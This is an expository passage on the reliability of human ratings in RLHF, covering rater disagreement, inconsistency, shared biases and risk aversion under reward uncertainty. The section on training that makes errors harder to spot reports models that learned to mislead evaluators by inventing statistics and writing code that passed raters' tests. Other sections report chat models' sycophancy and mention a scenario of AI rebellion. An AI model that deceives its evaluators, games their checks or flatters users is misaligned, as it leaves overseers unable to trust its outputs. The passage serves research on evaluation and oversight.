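Wang and colleagues also calculated the 0.89 figure after removing much of the disagreement, so it does not measure how far people agree when they first read two replies. For each pair, they kept only the three ratings closest to one another, and they discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points. Three ratings within two points of each other have an average squared gap of at most 2.7, compared with about 7.6 or more for two ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. The filter alone therefore guarantees a weighted kappa of roughly 0.65 when gaps are counted in scale points. The remaining ratings may well be better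 training data.

Wang and colleagues explain that a large disagreement suggests either that the task was too subjective or that some raters overlooked something important. These are very different reasons for deleting a comparison, and there are others. Raters might be comparing two replies to the user who was thinking of leaving a job for university, one encouraging and one listing the risks. A careless rater may skim both and click on either. Two attentive raters may interpret the unclear phrase "more helpful" differently, one as more informative and the other as more supportive. Someone may have no settled opinion and choose only because the form requires an answer. Two people may also understand the question the same way but hold different values, for example about whether an adviser should encourage people to take risks.

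### The same rater, asked again

A rater with a firm view should give similar answers on different days. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings fail this test because the rater had no preference to report. They draw on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with the answers they had given months earlier. Later experiments found that people often form a preference while answering, and that wording affects it. For example, people choose differently when told of a 90 per cent survival rate than when told of a 10 per cent mortality rate. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better, but they expect problems with judgements about harm, political neutrality or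 emotional support.

The researchers looked for inconsistency in individual raters' scores in two public datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chat models' replies, and PluriHarms contains scores from 0 to 100 for how harmful a prompt is. The researchers used a neural network to find similar prompts that the same person had scored, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent) were inconsistent.

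Both rates probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical replies. In the others, the rater may have had good reason to change the score. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are eligible. An appendix applies the same similarity threshold to a wider pool of 43,933 pairs and finds 54.9 per cent inconsistent.

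The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of these pairs. Under the definitions in their appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results came from people who scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as they should have. Without those results, the rate would be about 20 per cent.

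The other three PluriHarms pairs are better evidence, because the team considered the two prompts in each to be the same request reworded. In 16.7 per cent of cases, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Across all raters, the average was 80 for the first wording and 65 for the second. Adding raters would not remove a shift like this, because the wording changed the group's average. However, one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a rater could reasonably find "ignoring alarms" more sinister.

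The PRISM team examined 44 cases in which the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 89 and then 15 to a correct explanation of whether a geocache can be buried.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by likely cause:

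- They labelled 25 as non-attitudes, meaning that the rater had no real preference. The greeting and the geocache answer belong here.
- They labelled 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have seen it as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
- They attributed four to confusion or inattention. In one, the model had merely repeated the user's question, and the rater gave it 47 and 1.
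- They considered one a real but unsettled opinion, about a model agreeing with a political statement.

This sorting is the weakest part of the study. The researchers called a case a non-attitude largely when they could not think of a reason for anyone to care about the reply. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks or similar went into this group. The researchers treat the link between content and cause as support for their categories, but they had used the content to assign the cause. A rater who clicked carelessly on a greeting would produce the same scores as one who had no opinion about it. The 44 cases were also chosen from inconsistent ratings, so they do not show how often people repeat a score.

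For each theme in PluriHarms, such as privacy, Ghafouri and colleagues compared the spread of a person's scores within the theme with the spread of a random selection of that person's scores. They classed people with a relatively wide spread within themes as inconsistent, and these people rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the others. The team then simulated panels of five raters, as a developer with a small budget might use, and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. In the paper's most quoted result, they report that filtering out the more inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

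Their appendix reports that in this simulation, compared with panels drawn from everyone, 17 labels flipped when only the more consistent half voted and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. Labels on borderline prompts evidently depend on who is on the panel, but this does not establish that the more consistent half was right. Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harmfulness, so a rater who distinguishes serious requests from mild ones will have a wider spread of scores than one who scores the whole theme at 90.

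Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that existing statistical models can already represent noisy raters, for example by giving each person a reliability parameter. They agree that a person who prefers A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference that a model can learn, but argue that such models do not distinguish this from having no preference or from reacting to the wording. They add that inconsistent raters leaned towards lower harm scores instead of scattering around the average. They answer the objection that raters were inattentive by pointing out that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. This makes carelessness a less likely explanation for the overall pattern but does not rule it out in any particular case.

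They also consider whether testing for consistency costs too much. In their example, a project with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would spend $250 to repeat 5 per cent of them. Screening raters by background would be cheaper still, but age, politics, education and similar traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in other datasets, or whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model.

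### Criteria and scales

Raters who score consistently may still interpret the criteria differently. In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) tested whether efforts to raise agreement solve this. Six pairs of researchers scored chatbot replies for appropriateness, information content and resemblance to a human reply. Each pair started from the same one-sentence definitions and worked out its own detailed rules. Two pairs scored the same 50 replies repeatedly, discussing their differences between rounds, until their average kappa exceeded 0.7.

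The members of each of those two pairs agreed closely with each other but less with the other pair. One pair defined information content as how specific a reply was, while the other counted its length and factual accuracy. Crowd workers then applied the written rules to 400 replies. For information content, kappa was only 0.09 among workers using the first pair's rules, 0.20 among those using the second pair's, and 0.13 between the two groups. For appropriateness, the figures were 0.37, 0.58 and 0.37, so people seem to share an idea of what an appropriate reply is even without detailed rules.

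Lee and colleagues conclude that high agreement does not prove that the ratings measure what the researcher wants. The experiment was small, and co-authors of the paper wrote the rules. Even so, it shows how a team can raise agreement by settling borderline cases arbitrarily. Different decisions would have produced an equally consistent dataset but a different reward.

How raters record their judgements also affects how far they agree. In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) asked four groups of 40 crowd workers to judge replies in 50 Reddit conversations. One group used a six-point scale. Another used magnitude estimation, scoring each reply relative to a human-written one worth 100. The other two groups ranked the replies or used a reference score calculated from a formula.

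The intraclass correlation measures agreement as the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. For readability it was 0.59 on the six-point scale, 0.75 for ranking and 0.95 with the human reply as reference, although that last figure was not statistically significant. For coherence the corresponding figures were 0.77, 0.80 and 0.92.

The reference reply may have produced some of this agreement artificially. The correlation between a reply's readability and coherence scores was 0.1 on the six-point scale, but 0.79 with the reference reply. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. If raters all start from 100 and adjust a little, they will agree with each other but may no longer distinguish readability from coherence.

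### Experts with different standards

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies that four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, gave to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising. Each then independently scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the severity of possible harm.

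The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the factor. Researchers commonly treat values below 0.40 as poor. Raters disagreed more about replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations (an average deviation of 0.60 points for each) than about replies on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (0.46 points).

The lowest correlation was for boundaries, meaning how clearly the model explained its limits. One psychiatrist gave 92 per cent of the replies a 2 for boundaries. In a later interview, this psychiatrist said that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another accepted a reply that suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and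 that an average of their scores represents none of them.

Some of this disagreement would disappear in the comparisons that RLHF normally uses. If one person scores every reply exactly two points higher than another does, the intraclass correlation is low even though they would always choose the same reply. The most lenient psychiatrist's scores were 0.55 points higher overall, on average. But differences in strictness cannot explain all of the disagreement, because a psychiatrist who gives nearly every reply a 2 for boundaries has hardly ranked them.

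The interviews make different values a plausible cause of the disagreement, but they cannot establish how much of it values explain. There were only three raters, all trained in the United States, and each scored a reply only once, so the study could not measure how consistently a rater would score the same reply. The boundaries factor also shows how an unclear question can hide a difference in values. If a rubric stated that an explicit reminder is necessary, the scores would probably converge because the rubric's author had decided the question, but the psychiatrists might still disagree about whether that decision was right.

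### Reliable averages from unreliable ratings

These low figures seem to conflict with evidence that people can evaluate conversation very consistently. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers of some chatbot competitions had abandoned human ratings of live conversations as too unreliable. Ji and colleagues developed a cheap method of collecting such ratings, and when they repeated their own evaluation, the two sets of results correlated at 0.969.

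Averaging can reconcile the two findings. If a single rating has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ independent ratings has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

The psychiatrists' ratings, pooled over all eight factors, had a single-rater reliability of 0.269. The formula gives 0.525 for the average of three raters, which matches the figure Jafari and colleagues report. Averaging about 85 such raters would raise the reliability to 0.97. An evaluation that compares a handful of chatbots can average many ratings for each one, so its results can be repeatable even if individual raters are erratic. RLHF usually has only a few ratings for each of many thousands of pairs. A reward model does some averaging by learning from similar comparisons, but unusual prompts have fewer of these.

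Averaging ratings works well against carelessness, because random clicks cancel out, but less well against the other causes of disagreement. If half the raters judge how informative a reply is and half judge how supportive it is, the average measures neither. Where people have no settled opinion, the average may mostly reflect the wording or the order of the replies. Where their values differ, the average is a compromise that a developer has chosen, perhaps without noticing, and whether to choose it is a separate problem from measuring it.

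Developers can partly separate the causes of disagreement before averaging the ratings. Repeating items shows which raters change their answers. Adding a few obviously bad replies, such as one that just repeats the question, helps distinguish careless raters from undecided ones. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, repetition cannot detect people who consistently apply different meanings of "helpful". To find these people, developers have to interview raters, or make the question more specific and see whether the disagreement shrinks.

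The cause also affects how cautious a trainer should be. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving inconsistently rated items a higher uncertainty, which risk-averse training could penalise. That could be sensible for a reply to a suicidal user, since the psychiatrists disagreed about what was safe. But for the greeting that received 10, 50 and 100, it would penalise a harmless reply because a rater had no reason to prefer one score to another.

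## Which mistakes do raters share, and does assistance correct them?

Suppose the user who was thinking of leaving a job for university asks, "Will the credits from my unfinished degree still count?" Reply A is "Yes, universities keep your credits on file and will accept them." Reply B is "It depends on the university, and some set a time limit, so ask before you resign." B is correct, but A sounds more useful, and each rater has a 70 per cent chance of choosing it. A majority vote of three raters then picks the wrong reply 78 per cent of the time, and a vote of eleven does so 92 per cent of the time. If raters were only careless and each chose A 30 per cent of the time, voting would reduce the error to 22 per cent with three raters and 8 per cent with eleven.

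Training then enlarges the mistake. A reward model that learns the 70 per cent preference exactly scores A 0.85 higher than B. Suppose the starting model writes B nine times as often as A. Under the exact solution given earlier, the trained policy writes A about one time in five when $\beta$ = 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time when $\beta$ = 0.1. Random errors largely cancel out across similar replies, but raters' shared liking for confident answers does not, so the policy can raise its score on every prompt by sounding confident. Several reward models trained on these ratings would also agree about A, so comparing scores across an ensemble would not reveal the mistake.

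### Length and tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowd workers to score 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most of them written by language models, from 1 to 5. Scores rose with length until the replies became repetitive. This is weak evidence of a bias, since a longer answer may contain more of what the reader needs. Stronger evidence comes from a training experiment by Singhal and colleagues, which Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. A language model trained against a reward model fitted to Stack Exchange votes produced long replies of lower quality.

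The evidence on tone is stronger. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave language models a hidden instruction to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowd workers marked whether each reply contained a factual error, and the three researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

| Instruction to the model | Replies with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
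|---|---|---|
| Answer authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The two columns show opposite trends. Crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative replies, where the researchers found the most, even though the workers' instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

The sample was small. The researchers' percentages correspond to about 14 errors in 57 authoritative replies and 6 in 48 cautious ones, so the ordering of the three conditions could partly be due to chance. Cautious replies also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Neither the small sample nor the difference in length explains why the crowd missed so many of the errors in the authoritative replies.

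Overall quality scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive a reply seemed. Good replies may come across as assertive, so the correlation alone does not establish a bias. But factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals to answer did, and a reward model trained on such scores would learn the same weighting.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in the ratings. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness judgements and had GPT-4 compare each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. They used a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature affected the rater's choice. It correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters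 trained on the same dataset.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which reply raters preferred, though not always the top one. No single feature changed a reply's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies. In a separate test, people usually, but not reliably, preferred a correction to a well-written reply that confirmed a user's mistake.

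A preference for agreement is a mistake only when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far each reply in three datasets of human choices validated the user's claim, and whether the claim was valid. Among pairs that differed in validation, the more validating reply won 59 per cent of the time in Anthropic's dataset and in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. It won 52 per cent of the time in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets.

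Much of this preference was harmless because the user had made a valid claim. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more validating reply's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, but was slightly below it in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the rating procedure contributes to the difference between datasets, since Chatbot Arena's voters choose the answer they personally like. If so, a developer can reduce this shared error by changing who rates and what they are asked.

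Biased ratings may also explain less of chat models' sycophancy than researchers have often assumed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy at each training stage of three openly documented models. Training on preferences raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the earlier stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

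This result weakens the claim that human raters are the main source, but does not rule it out. The three models were trained on preferences using direct preference optimisation or a related method, so the study did not test hard optimisation against a separate reward model. The example answers could also have come from models shaped by earlier ratings.

Users show a clearer preference for agreement in studies that ask them about their own conversations. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), the average respect rating was 3.66 for an AI designed to be objective and 4.47 for a strongly sycophantic one. The ordinary version's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the sycophantic versions, so users rated the AI lower when it was less agreeable than usual, but little higher when it was more flattering.

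*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. Given a choice of response styles, a majority preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. Over three weeks, users of sycophantic AI also became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, an effect that ratings given right after a reply could not have captured.

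A sycophantic reply can also affect the judgement of the person who rates it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Someone persuaded like this will sincerely rate the advice as sound, which may be part of why OpenAI's user tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy.

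### When training makes errors harder to spot

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes shared mistakes more common. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model for each task with RLHF, then asked people to judge 250 replies from before training and 250 from after. The 35 people who judged the reading task, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes and could consult the passage. The ten programmers who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

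Training barely improved correctness in any of the three set-ups, but people approved of the replies more often.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
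| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column relates to the example about university credits. Before the model's training, people accepted fewer than half of its wrong answers, so a majority vote would on average have helped. After training, they accepted 65 to 70 per cent of the wrong answers in the reading task, so a vote would on average have made things worse. Lack of effort does not explain the change, since readers used their full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

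The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the rater wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests people thought to run. One such program passed 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent but failed the rater's first test.

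Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of a standard RLHF procedure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and disagreed. In the reading task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward answers for being plausible but not for being correct. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the passage, which by GPT-4o's estimate was too little to determine the answer in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

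Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the whole passage accounted for most of the improvement. They did not repeat the human ratings, the reading task with the specialised reward model, or the programming experiment.

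Wen's team replied that it had deliberately limited the reward models' information to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, and that nothing in the training directly rewarded deception. It added that developers with less computing power commonly cut long texts. The team still called the behaviour unintended, but accepted that others could distinguish intended from unintended behaviour differently.

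The reply is reasonable as a defence of an experiment on poorly informed supervision, but the paper did not disclose the missing passages. Its figures therefore should not be used to estimate the effects of ordinary RLHF. They show that a model trained by an uninformed judge can learn arguments that also mislead people who have the facts in front of them. In open-ended conversation, the reward model often has just as little information, since it may not have access to the university's rules on old credits.

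### What Google's raters liked and its users did not

Raters can also share a habit of judging each reply by itself. In *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Ryu and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot to talk about animals in Google Assistant. About a dozen people held 20,000 conversations with an earlier version and rated its possible next remarks from −3 to 7. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train several new versions to earn a high total rating over the whole conversation, with later ratings discounted. For the most far-sighted versions, they multiplied a rating by 0.95 for each remark of delay, so a rating five remarks ahead kept 77 per cent of its weight. For the most short-sighted, they multiplied it by 0.8, which left 33 per cent.

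Raters then held 200 conversations with each version. On average, they rated the short-sighted one highest (6.53) and one of the far-sighted ones lowest (5.17). From December 2021 to January 2022, Cohen and colleagues also tested the versions on users of Google Assistant, comparing each with a chatbot trained only to choose the best next remark. The far-sighted version that raters had liked least did best. Its conversations were 30 per cent longer than that chatbot's, users thanked or praised it 32 per cent more often, and they said things like "stop" 18 per cent less often. The raters' favourite had conversations no longer than that chatbot's, and it received 6 per cent less praise and 27 per cent more complaints.

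Cohen and colleagues conjecture that raters favour short-term quality. The successful version often proposed a new animal or asked what the user wanted next. This may look like a distraction to someone scoring a transcript, but it gives a curious user a reason to continue. They also mention that the high variance of the ratings may explain the mismatch. The reported spread was 2.29 points for the lowest-rated version and 1.44 for the highest. If these are standard deviations, the 1.36-point gap between the two versions is about seven times its standard error, so noise is unlikely to explain it unless a few people supplied most of the ratings.

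The conjecture fits the two extremes better than the rest of the results. If raters were short-sighted, they should have most liked the chatbots trained only for the next remark, but those scored 5.67 and 5.75, in the middle of the range. The raters' favourite differed from the users' favourite in its network and in a penalty that kept it close to familiar behaviour, so its dullness may have had other causes. Longer conversations are an imperfect measure of quality, as XiaoIce's developers found, although the changes in praise and complaints support the same conclusion here.

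### Evidence, critiques, experts and AI raters

One remedy is to make the model support its claims with sources that a rater can check, as in Sparrow. The rerun of the reading task, in which the model had to support its answer with quotations, is the closest thing here to a controlled test. The reward model's instructions distinguished quotations that matched the passage from those that did not. Accuracy stayed near chance when the passage was cut but reached 72 per cent with the full passage. Citations seem to help much more when the judge can read the source around them, but the comparison does not isolate this effect because the model also saw more text during training.

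More than a quarter of the answers were still wrong. Checking quotations catches invented ones but not genuine ones chosen selectively. Wen and colleagues found that their trained model also defended wrong answers with genuine fragments of the passage, and raters who tried to verify these against the text had trouble.

Another remedy is a critique, in which a second model points out possible faults before the rater decides. Wen and colleagues observe that most research on assisting raters has not tested the assistance on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones that matter here. Hosking and colleagues ran a controlled test of a simpler form of guidance. One group of crowd workers checked each reply against a list of error types before giving an overall score, while another group gave only the score. For almost every error type, the first group's scores tracked the errors more closely.

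Using such a list makes the overall score depend more on the errors a rater notices, but it does not help with the errors they miss. The workers who overlooked most factual errors in authoritative replies were using one. A critique could do better by pointing to the sentence that is wrong. But the critique is also confident text written by a language model, so a rater who trusts assertive answers may also trust an assertive critique that is mistaken.

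Experts notice more errors: on authoritative replies, the researchers in the same study found factual errors about eleven times as often as crowd workers did. But the researchers also knew what the experiment was about and took care over a small sample, so the comparison doesn't separate expertise from time and motivation. Time alone may matter a great deal. Experienced readers given three minutes misjudged the untrained model's answers 41 to 43 per cent of the time, while the correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Expertise also helps less when the doubt is about values, as the three psychiatrists' incompatible standards showed.

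The last option is to replace human raters with a language model. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used to detect inappropriate agreement matched human verdicts on 92 per cent of 299 examples and 93 per cent of another 99. It had detailed definitions and worked examples, and it assessed whether the user's claim was valid before judging the reply. Instructions matter for reward models too. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of several replies. The chosen replies were more truthful when they first showed the model a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for the truth.

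An AI judge's instructions can also introduce the error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote pairs of rubrics for an AI judge, one emphasising a value such as supportiveness or empathy and the other playing it down, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model against each. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained to play them down. The team had chosen 20 values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random moved the result in both directions, so AI judges do not inevitably reward flattery. But when one model supplies all the labels, any error in its rubric affects every comparison, and repeating the comparisons will not average it out.

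## Does uncertainty about the reward justify risk aversion in principle?

Uncertainty about the reward does not by itself give a trainer a reason to be risk-averse. Suppose there are two possible replies to the user who was thinking of leaving a job for university. Reply A lists the pros and cons, and reply B says frankly that the plan looks like a way to escape a bad manager. The trainer has two hypotheses about the true reward. The candour hypothesis, which has probability 0.6, is that frankness helps people in this position. The tact hypothesis, which has probability 0.4, is that frankness puts them off thinking the matter through.

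| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the candour hypothesis | 1 | 3 |
| Reward on the tact hypothesis | 1 | −1 |
| Average reward | 1 | 1.4 |
| Worst case | 1 | −1 |

A trainer who maximises expected reward chooses B, while one who looks only at the worst case, the most extreme form of risk aversion, chooses A.

### The case for the average

The expected reward of a policy is a sum over replies, each reply's reward multiplied by its probability. If a policy sends B with probability $q$ and A otherwise, it earns $1 + 2q$ on the candour hypothesis and $1 - 2q$ on the tact hypothesis, which averages to $1 + 0.4q$. Averaging the two rewards first, to get 1 for A and 1.4 for B, gives the same $1 + 0.4q$. In general, for hypotheses $k$ with probabilities $p_k$,

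$$\sum_k p_k\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_k] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_k p_k\, r_k\Big]$$

So the choice depends only on the average reward, not on the spread around it. If B's reward were equally likely to be 101.4 or −98.6, B would still average 1.4 and the trainer should still choose it. The KL penalty doesn't change this, because it does not depend on the reward.

Ramachandran and Amir showed in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) that the same holds for long sequences of decisions. They were inferring a reward function from an expert's behaviour, which several reward functions can usually explain. A fixed policy's total reward is the sum of the rewards of the states it visits, weighted by how often and how soon it visits them. The policy that is best for the average reward function therefore has the highest expected total reward. It also has the smallest expected loss compared with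 the best policy for the true reward, because that benchmark does not depend on the policy chosen.

The paper claims this for losses combined across states in any of a family of ways, but its proof works only when the losses are added up. A loss equal to the largest shortfall in any state is not linear in the reward, so the best policy for it can depend on more than the average reward. The error is small, but it shows that an argument for caution has to start from either something non-linear in the trainer's aims or an average that is wrong.

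Many people nevertheless expect an agent that is unsure of its goal to act carefully until it knows more. In *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, the forum writer michaelcohen (2023) argues that this intuition depends on the agent expecting to learn. If the agent expects no future observation to change its beliefs, it will act as if its goal were known to be the weighted average of its candidate goals, however unsure it is. If it does expect to learn, it may have reason to wait or ask. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, so policy training brings no new information about the reward.

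A theorem from economics seems to strengthen the case. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person whose choices between gambles meet four conditions always chooses the gamble with the highest expected value on some scale, called utility. The conditions are that the person can compare any two gambles, that their preferences do not go in circles, that small enough changes in the odds do not reverse a strict preference, and that mixing two gambles with the same third one leaves their order unchanged.

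This still allows for disliking risk. Someone who prefers £400 for certain to an even chance of £1,000 or nothing has a utility scale on which £400 lies more than halfway from nothing to £1,000. If the rewards in the table were utilities in this sense, B's −1 would already include everything the trainer dislikes about a discouraged user, so penalising B again for being risky would count that dislike twice.

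### Scores that understate harm

RLHF, however, infers reward from raters' choices between replies, not between gambles, so a difference in reward reflects only how predictably raters choose one reply over another. Suppose 95 in 100 raters prefer a reply without spelling mistakes to the same reply with several, and 95 in 100 prefer advice to check the university's rules to advice to resign today. The gap in reward is about 3 in both cases, even though the spelling mistakes would do the user no harm and resigning today could lose them their income.

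Bad outcomes can therefore be worse than their scores reflect. If B scored −1 on the tact hypothesis for a harm that deserved −3, B's corrected expected reward would be 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6. This is less than A's 1, so the trainer should choose A.

That is a good reason to choose A, but a trainer who acts on it is still maximising expected value, using better estimates.

When nobody has measured the harm, a rule that gives bad possibilities extra weight can stand in for those better numbers. The rule is crude because it penalises a joke that might fall flat as heavily as medical advice that might be wrong, if their scores are equally uncertain. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) separately proposes training AI systems to value additional money and computing power less the more they have, so that a misaligned system would prefer modest, reliable payment to a risky rebellion.

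### Probabilities nobody trusts

The choice of B also depends on giving the candour hypothesis a probability of 0.6. If that probability is $p$, B's expected reward is $4p - 1$, so B beats A only if $p$ is above 0.5. A trainer might doubt that any single value of $p$ is right.

Many people treat such doubt differently from ordinary risk. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 in an unknown mixture. People tend to prefer betting on the known urn whichever colour wins, and no single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain both preferences. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out conditions under which a person values each option at its lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities and picks the option with the highest value. They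 weakened the fourth of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so that mixing two options with a certain outcome must preserve their order, but mixing them with another gamble need not.

The rule's choice between the two replies depends on how wide the set is. If $p$ lies between 0.55 and 0.65, B's lowest expected reward is 1.2 and the rule selects B. If $p$ lies between 0.4 and 0.8, B's lowest expected reward is 0.6 and the rule selects A. If $p$ could be anything from 0 to 1, the lowest is −1, which is the worst case in the table. Looking only at the worst case therefore amounts to claiming no knowledge of the probabilities.

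A Bayesian would reply that doubt about a probability is more uncertainty to average over. If $p$ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, the candour hypothesis has an overall probability of 0.6, and the trainer should again choose B. The trainer can reject this argument only by denying that they have defensible probabilities for the values of $p$. That is plausible for reward models. In an ensemble of five, each network usually gets a weight of 0.2 only because the trainer trained five of them, which is no evidence that each has a one-in-five chance of being right. But the trainer also has to justify the range from 0.4 to 0.8, and a narrower one reverses the choice.

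In a comment under michaelcohen's post, the researcher Rohin Shah raised two more basic problems. It is hard to construct a set of candidate goals that is sure to include the true one, and no fact about the world settles how an agent should interpret what it observes as evidence about goals. Shah thought maximising expected utility would be fine if neither problem existed.

Neither problem is a reason to optimise for the worst case rather than the average, because a worst-case rule takes the minimum over the listed hypotheses, and all of them may contain a mistake that raters share.

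### The optimiser's curse

A different argument for caution is that the average itself is likely to be too high for the option an optimiser picks. The optimiser picks the option with the highest estimate, and high estimates are disproportionately overestimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option therefore tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased taken alone. Its example, quoted in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all truly worth 0, with estimates normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85. With 16 options, as in best-of-16 sampling, the average shortfall would be about 1.77.

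The disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some of the original figures for this effect because of a simulation error, but the pattern remained.

The remedy Smith and Winkler propose is Bayesian. If true values have mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and an estimate $x$ has noise of variance $\sigma^2$, both normally distributed, the expected true value is

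$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(x - m)$$

With a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, Bayesian updating shrinks an estimate of 3 to 1.5. Options with an estimate of 3 are then worth 1.5 on average, even those chosen because their estimate was the highest, so the update removes the optimiser's curse without any risk aversion.

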